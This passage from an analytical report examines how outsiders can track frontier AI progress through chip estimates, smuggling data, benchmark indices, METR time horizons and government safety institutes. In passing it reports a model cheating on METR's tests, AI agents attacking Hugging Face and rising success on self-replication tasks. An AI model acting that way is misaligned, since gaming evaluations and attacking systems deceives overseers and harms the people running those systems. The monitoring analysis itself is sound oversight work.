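| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and DeepMind's assumed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and the lab's assumed share |
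| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Estimates for its data centers |

The OpenAI estimate depends on the company's cooperation, since it starts from OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 GW of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia models as everyone else. It also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill and got 1.64 million, which is very close to the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, the two methods agreed less well, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

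According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap, but OpenAI may also have misjudged its rival's capacity.

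The estimates also arrive late. Epoch AI published the December 2025 figures in September 2026. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled during 2025, and if it kept growing at that rate, it had nearly tripled from its December level by the time the figures came out.

### Huawei's output

China's largest designer of AI chips, Huawei, is much less open about sales, so analysts estimate its production from the parts that go into its Ascend chips. Each chip needs logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and memory to feed them data. Most Ascend models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips. Whichever part is scarcer limits production.

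Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded that memory was the scarcer part. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls, and China had acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Samsung alone delivered 7 million in the month between the announcement of American controls on HBM and their enforcement. Each Ascend 910C uses eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks for its 128 gigabytes of memory, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

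Published estimates of Huawei's output differ widely:

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, from Chinese HBM alone |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | – | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | – | 800,000 | 2 million |
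| US Commerce Department | – | 200,000 | – |

Epoch AI's figure for 2025 matches SemiAnalysis's but doesn't confirm it, because Epoch AI largely adopted SemiAnalysis's figure, which it considered the most detailed. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would leave out those with TSMC dies or Korean memory.

The Council on Foreign Relations figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire published in December 2025 to argue against loosening export controls. The figures are scenarios, and the median case follows reports that Huawei planned to make 300,000 to 400,000 chips. McGuire calls the high case double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues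 at SemiAnalysis give a similar range for 2026.

The disagreement about 2026 is mostly about which memory to include. Epoch AI adds up four sources:

- 750,000 chips with slower, ordinary memory
- 430,000 with HBM from the old stockpile, stretched by memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM

The two groups almost agree on Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues knew that Huawei could use slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed a chip with slower memory for the stage of answering a query where memory speed matters least.

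The estimate of smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch AI took the monthly revenue of two distributors that allegedly sold restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China and counted everything above their normal level as smuggled sales. It then divided that excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate the quantity. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

Even the item the groups agree on is in some doubt. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips would require about 960,000 Chinese stacks. Either that many stacks doesn't count as volume, or Huawei made fewer of these chips, or the memory came from somewhere else. Huawei admitted in September that supply could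 not keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

The disagreement makes little difference when comparing China with the United States. Epoch AI converts its count of 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at most. McGuire's high case gives about 4% for the same year. The disagreement matters more for judging whether a particular Chinese developer could assemble a cluster of 100,000 good chips. H100-equivalents also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because they use the speed on the data sheet. On paper the 910C has more than three quarters of an H100's speed, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that it reached only about 60% in practice.

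### Smuggled chips

Smuggling doesn't appear as a separate line in reported revenue, so smuggled chips can't be counted by dividing revenue by price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways, from chips that go missing outside China and from chips for sale inside it.

To estimate the number of missing chips, the analysts listed every case from 2024 and 2025 that they could find in indictments and press investigations. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could later locate only about 86,000 of them, and nobody has shown that the rest are in China.

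The analysts then had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. They assumed that between 10% and 80% of all smuggling is detected, with 25% as the middle value, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion. After discounting for false or exaggerated allegations, they got a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate of chips on sale in China multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, some offering a few chips and others thousands, so the calculation uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

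Combining the two estimates gave 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. The combined range is narrower than either separate range because the analysts averaged the two results. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but several cases appear in both lists.

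Other estimates are similar in size, but they rely on some of the same figures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI used CNAS's figures for sellers and volumes, and the newsletter ChinaTalk based its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents on CNAS's estimate for 2024.

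### What governments can add

American officials have records that private trackers lack. Exporters must declare what they are shipping and who will receive it, and those that need a licence must also name the end user. Officials can also stop a shipment, inspect a warehouse or seize a suspect's messages. In the Supermicro case, they had put a hold on deliveries to the suspected front company long before the public learned of it from the indictment. Prosecutors allege that this company was buying far more servers than it could store or use.

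But customs and licensing records contain only what the parties declared. TSMC's paperwork for the Huawei dies named a different Chinese customer, Sophgo. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that reverse engineering revealed the match with Huawei's chips, but by then TSMC had probably shipped more than 2 million of the dies.

Inspections can fail too. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. By the time of the testimony, journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks. In another case on Epoch AI's list, a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, but the broker still apparently got the chips to China. More enforcement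 staff would help only if they could detect relabeled servers.

Some of China's computing power is in other countries. Under the rules in force in early 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips there. An export record could correctly show chips arriving in Malaysia while the person using them is in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. The article expresses hope that officials have a credible secret estimate. The only figure they have published, the Commerce Department's 200,000, is the lowest of the estimates for 2025.

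### From chips to a ceiling on training compute

Once analysts have a chip count, they can work out how large a model the owner could train. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

Training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at 40% utilization. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so:

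100,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The chip count may be the most reliable number in that calculation, because outsiders rarely know the utilization or the length of a training run. If utilization could be anywhere from 20% to 50% and the run could last from 60 to 180 days, the highest compute estimate is 7.5 times the lowest, even if the chip count is exact.

The speed in the formula also assumes 8-bit arithmetic. Developers can instead train with more precise 16-bit numbers, at half the theoretical speed. In SemiAnalysis tests that Blablová and Rahman cite, H100s reached at most 75% of that lower speed on bare matrix multiplication, with none of the delays of a real training run. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform about 5.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The example's result is therefore close to the maximum for 16-bit training, but an efficient 8-bit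 run could exceed it.

Applying the same assumptions to all of OpenAI's estimated computing power at the end of 2025 gives about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days. OpenAI can't have come near that in a single run, because its chips were also serving around a billion users. Epoch AI estimates that the company split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, research and development took a larger share, most of which went to experiments instead of final training runs. Sales records, like satellite images, would not show a developer moving chips from one use to another.

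National chip totals can be even more misleading. Blablová and Rahman calculated in July 2025 that Huawei's chips could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations a year together. But dozens of Chinese developers shared those chips, used many of them to run existing models, and used large clusters inefficiently. Blablová and Rahman judged that the chips were probably not enough to create leading models.

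### Better algorithms

Even an exact figure for training compute would not show how capable the model is, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

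That uncertainty grows quickly. Suppose a developer needed the full 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach some level of capability. Two years later, the requirement would have fallen as follows:

| Time for the requirement to halve | Operations needed after two years | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 30,000 |
| 8 months | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 12,500 |
| 5 months | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |

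A monitor that watched only for clusters of 100,000 chips would miss the second developer in every row. In the bottom row, that developer's cluster would fit in one corner of an ordinary data center.

The data end in 2023, so the current rate could be outside this range. The estimate also describes average progress across models that researchers could study. A company that found a much better training method and kept it secret would move ahead of the trend without buying more chips, and outsiders would have no sign of it until they could test one of its models.

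## Testing released models and extrapolating trends

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test how well it performs tasks. Unlike counting chips, testing can reveal the effect of a secret training method. Several independent groups test most major releases and plot the results against time to estimate how fast AI is improving. Many forecasts of AI progress start from their charts.

### Which tests need permission

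Anyone who pays for an account can test a public model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send the model questions over the internet. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes one such test. The testers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answer reasoning problems without writing out its reasoning first. They estimated that it would solve about half of the problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes on this measure by 2028.

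Outside evaluators can test a model through its API without special permission only while the company keeps it publicly available. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a new set of test tasks, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models on its chart, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Anyone can download and keep open-weight models, so a company can't withdraw them in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several open-weight models it has tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking from China.

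Tests of unreleased models are cooperation-dependent evidence, even if outsiders choose the questions and run the tests themselves.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Most models from 2022 would score near zero on a test hard enough for today's models, so no single benchmark can show how far AI has come since then.

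The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking 41 benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

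A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The first two rows below use Epoch AI's figures, and the last two apply the formula to higher capability levels.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
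|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 162 | 79% | 97% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates the models at 140 and 150 much better, but it can barely tell 162 from 166.

A Bayesian statistical model uses only the benchmark scores to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, giving a range of plausible values for each. The published ECI is the average of an AI model's range, with a 90% interval around it. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the gap between those two models. Because the calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, any steady rise over time comes from the scores.

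In autumn 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By November, two newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places.

A single overall score can conceal large differences between fields. Astra scored 170 on the version of the index that uses only mathematics benchmarks, but 164 on the software engineering version, on which Fable 5.1 scored 167. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, mentions an earlier analysis that found a second pattern in the scores, a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. This pattern, named "Claudiness" in that analysis, is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Someone worried about AI speeding up AI research would probably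 care more about the software score than the overall one.

The index also needs a continuing supply of hard benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a very strong new model could fail to qualify until someone tests it on harder benchmarks.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a rival measure, the Intelligence Index, which combines scores from benchmarks that the firm runs itself. In mid-November 2026, the index also ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used ECI as its main scale and repeated the analysis with Artificial Analysis's index and with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Its two main results on capability had the same direction on all three scales.

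### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete in half of its attempts. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

METR's task suite in early 2026 had about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new freelancer could do in two hours. METR generally estimates the time when it has no reliable human measurement, and only 5 of the 31 long tasks have measured human times.

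The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or 71 minutes in this case.

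To get error bars, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve to each one. The resulting interval often extends a factor of two in both directions.

| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
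| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

METR (2026) used Opus 4.6 to show how much the estimated time horizon depends on the analysis. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. When METR counted all tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the curve dropped more steeply and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Using only the tasks that METR keeps secret gave 7 hours 11 minutes. Noise in the human completion times might be inflating the leading models' horizons by enough to justify a 30% cut, though METR couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%. In March 2026 METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

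The suite had few hard tasks left by then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the early version of Mythos Preview, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June METR couldn't give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

METR then added much longer tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure." Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

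These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overestimates every task's length by the same factor, each model's horizon is too long by that factor and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, though. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

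Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relationship between human time and AI difficulty take any smooth shape. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model improving at a constant rate would move quickly through that range and appear to accelerate.

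The tasks may also not represent other kinds of work well, because most have answers that a computer can check. Models did much worse on METR's newer tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organization sets for its employees.

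*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks completed 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam estimated the horizons from ECI scores instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. That must account for some of the gap, but a factor of 33 is hard to explain that way. An outside monitor can use the time horizon to judge whether AI is improving faster than last year, but shouldn't read "a working week" as a description of what a model can do in an office.

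### Telling a faster trend from noise

Monitors would most like to detect an acceleration in progress, since it could be the first public sign that AI is helping to build its successors. Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could detect one. They fit two connected straight lines to the scores of leading models, with the join at whatever date fits best, and count it as an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

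Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which every model suddenly began improving twice as fast. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two or three months. It also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. If a real doubling began in one of every ten periods and the method caught every one, about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

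On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of the paper's units a year, or very roughly from 8 to 16 ECI points. That 1.95-fold increase is just short of the threshold. METR's chart shows a speed-up at about the same time. Fithian's flat stretch might explain some of the speed-up in METR's chart, since leading models were crossing that range of task lengths in 2023 and 2024. It wouldn't explain the break in an index built from other benchmarks.

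It took a long time to be confident about this break because the two trends separate slowly compared with the error bars. If two trends start at the same horizon, and one doubles every seven months and the other every four, the faster one is ahead by a factor of 1.6 after six months. It takes more than nine months to get ahead by a factor of two, which is METR's typical uncertainty about a single model. Comparing models that took the same tasks helps somewhat, because they share part of the error. But only a few models set records each year, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that an early claim of faster growth rested on six data points. The same post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

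Even a clear jump may not mean a lasting change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on private data from the company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes its main public result, that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, measured on the company's internal version of ECI. The uncertainty is large, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

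dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph without its trend lines. METR had argued against the possibility that Anthropic made a single leap with its larger Mythos models and then carried on as before. But dprkay found that a leap followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as the earlier trend also fits the data well. The two readings lead to very different forecasts for 2027, and only a handful of models separate them.

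Public scores alone would not have revealed a doubling. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about 13 months later. That is about 15 points a year, close to the pace after the 2024 break, though comparing two endpoints is crude. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up, since Ho and colleagues had scored Claude Opus 4 well below GPT-5. The strongest evidence of acceleration in 2026 came from inside a company, and an analyst with only the public ECI chart would have had little reason to raise an alarm.

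### How the forecasts did

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

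| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

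The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

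Todd graded forecasts that included Todd's own and admits to missing badly on mathematics, which makes the account more believable. But the results in the table aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2025 would have missed on most of the forecasts at once, so the scoring shows that forecasters were wrong about one period. They might err in the other direction in the next. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

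In another survey, which Epoch AI scored, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, very close to the result of 40.7%. The same respondents expected 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but the result was 82%.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. The long time needed to confirm a break in the trend therefore made the forecasts less accurate. Todd had also misjudged the relative size of score gains. On the S-shaped curve that ECI uses, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to a little under 20%.

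Forecasts for Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems, depend heavily on the curve chosen. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and Epoch AI (2025) reported 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November. A straight line through those two points predicts 54% for September 2026, while an S-shaped curve predicts 91%. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that month and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

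The curve's success is partly luck. The tier has about 50 problems, so a score of 5% means two or three correct answers. One more correct answer in July 2025 would have lowered the prediction to about 80%, and one fewer would have raised it to about 97%. With scores at 97.6%, the tier can't be used to measure further improvement, so forecasters following mathematics have to switch to harder problems and start a new trend line.

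### How far ahead the internal models are

All of these charts describe released models. METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, so the chart gives outsiders no advance warning, even if METR tested the model for its developer months earlier. Running the test takes at least another week or two, and METR skips some models.

The published estimates of how far internal models are ahead vary a lot. The shortest comes from dprkay, who noticed that two unreleased models on METR's Anthropic graph have the same dates as public ones but score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. Buck's guess of 2.5 months and the delays for GPT-4 and o1 are longer. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each lead corresponds to a different gap in capability:

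| Lead over public models | Basis | Internal horizon compared with public |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | dprkay, from two Anthropic models | 1.1 times as long |
| 2.5 months | Buck's guess about working inside a company | 1.6 times |
| 7 months | OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-4 | 3.8 times |
| 10 months | How long OpenAI kept o1 secret | 6.9 times |

If public models have a horizon of one working week, a ten-month lead would mean that the company had a model capable of about seven weeks' work. The two long delays probably overstate the current lead, because they date from 2022–2024, when progress was slower and fewer companies were racing to release. The three-week figure is probably too low. It covers only models that Anthropic allowed METR to show, and it fits poorly with Mills's report that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far stronger than their public ones. For late 2026, a lead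 of one to several months seems a reasonable guess, but outsiders can't check it for a particular company.

### Who pays for the tests

Epoch AI is a nonprofit founded in 2022. It has a few dozen staff, which implies a budget of at least several million dollars a year. For much of its history, its main funder has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It also does work for the companies it tracks. Google DeepMind paid for the research behind ECI, and two of the paper's five authors worked there. Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product. The formula and code are public, so anyone who suspects it favors Google's models can refit it.

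FrontierMath caused a more serious dispute. OpenAI had commissioned and paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's record score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for transparency. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Epoch AI kept back a set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

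OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3, but the released version scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This gap shows why an outside test of the released product is more useful than a score the company announces. It doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the company may have used a different version of the model and let it compute for longer. Since Epoch AI can run its own tests on public models, the funding gives OpenAI less influence over the results than it had over the disclosure. But OpenAI's prior access to the problems is still an advantage that other developers don't have.

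METR's independence varies by project. It can measure the time horizons of public models without the developers' permission. But METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens, the units in which companies bill for using a model. Without this help, METR could still run the tests, but they would cost more.

METR could not do its work on unreleased models and company practices without the developers' cooperation. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 weren't misleading. METR's tests of how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own AI agents also needed consent, as did its investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

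The study of acceleration at Anthropic gave METR its deepest view of the company's internal models, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know that it believes AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but can't see most of its reasons. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, relays informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

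## What government AI safety institutes can see

Government institutes get three kinds of evidence about frontier models. They can test any public model, as Epoch AI and METR do. They can test a model before its release if the developer agrees. Some laws also require developers to file information about their models and accidents. Only tests of public models count as outside monitoring.

### Staff, money and powers

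The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. In 2025 it had an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024.

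AISI gets early access to models through voluntary arrangements. According to its blog, in late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The blog also lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, a small fraction of the British budget. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, which may give companies that want to sell to the government a reason to cooperate.

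The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on other areas of AI policy. It matters here mainly because the Commission has the legal power to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers that refuse.

### What the law makes developers disclose

| Law | Whom it covers | What developers must disclose | Internal models |
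|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, a report on each new model at release, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | Covered by the framework and by regular confidential summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | A safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Covered by the framework |
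| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents on request, notice that a model crosses the threshold, and serious incidents | Mostly outside its reach |

SB 53 requires the most information about internal use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

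The state therefore learns what a developer has concluded about extreme danger, but it doesn't get test scores. If an internal model had doubled the speed of a company's research and the company judged it safe, the summary might not mention the speed-up. The law also requires the developer to publish a report on each new model, but only once it makes the model available to someone else, so a model kept internal wouldn't need one.

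SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger to the authorities. Such reports would be independent evidence.

New York's amended law largely follows California's wording but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. California shortens its own deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU AI Act could in principle give the earliest notice of a new model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. But the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, also exclude a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights.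 It is debatable whether a model that writes most of a chatbot's code is essential to that chatbot.

None of these laws sends the information directly to AISI or CAISI. The institutes still get most of their technical evidence by running tests.

### The UK's Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarized two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems.

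| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below the experts in 2022 | 60% above |
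| Simplified steps toward self-replication | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |

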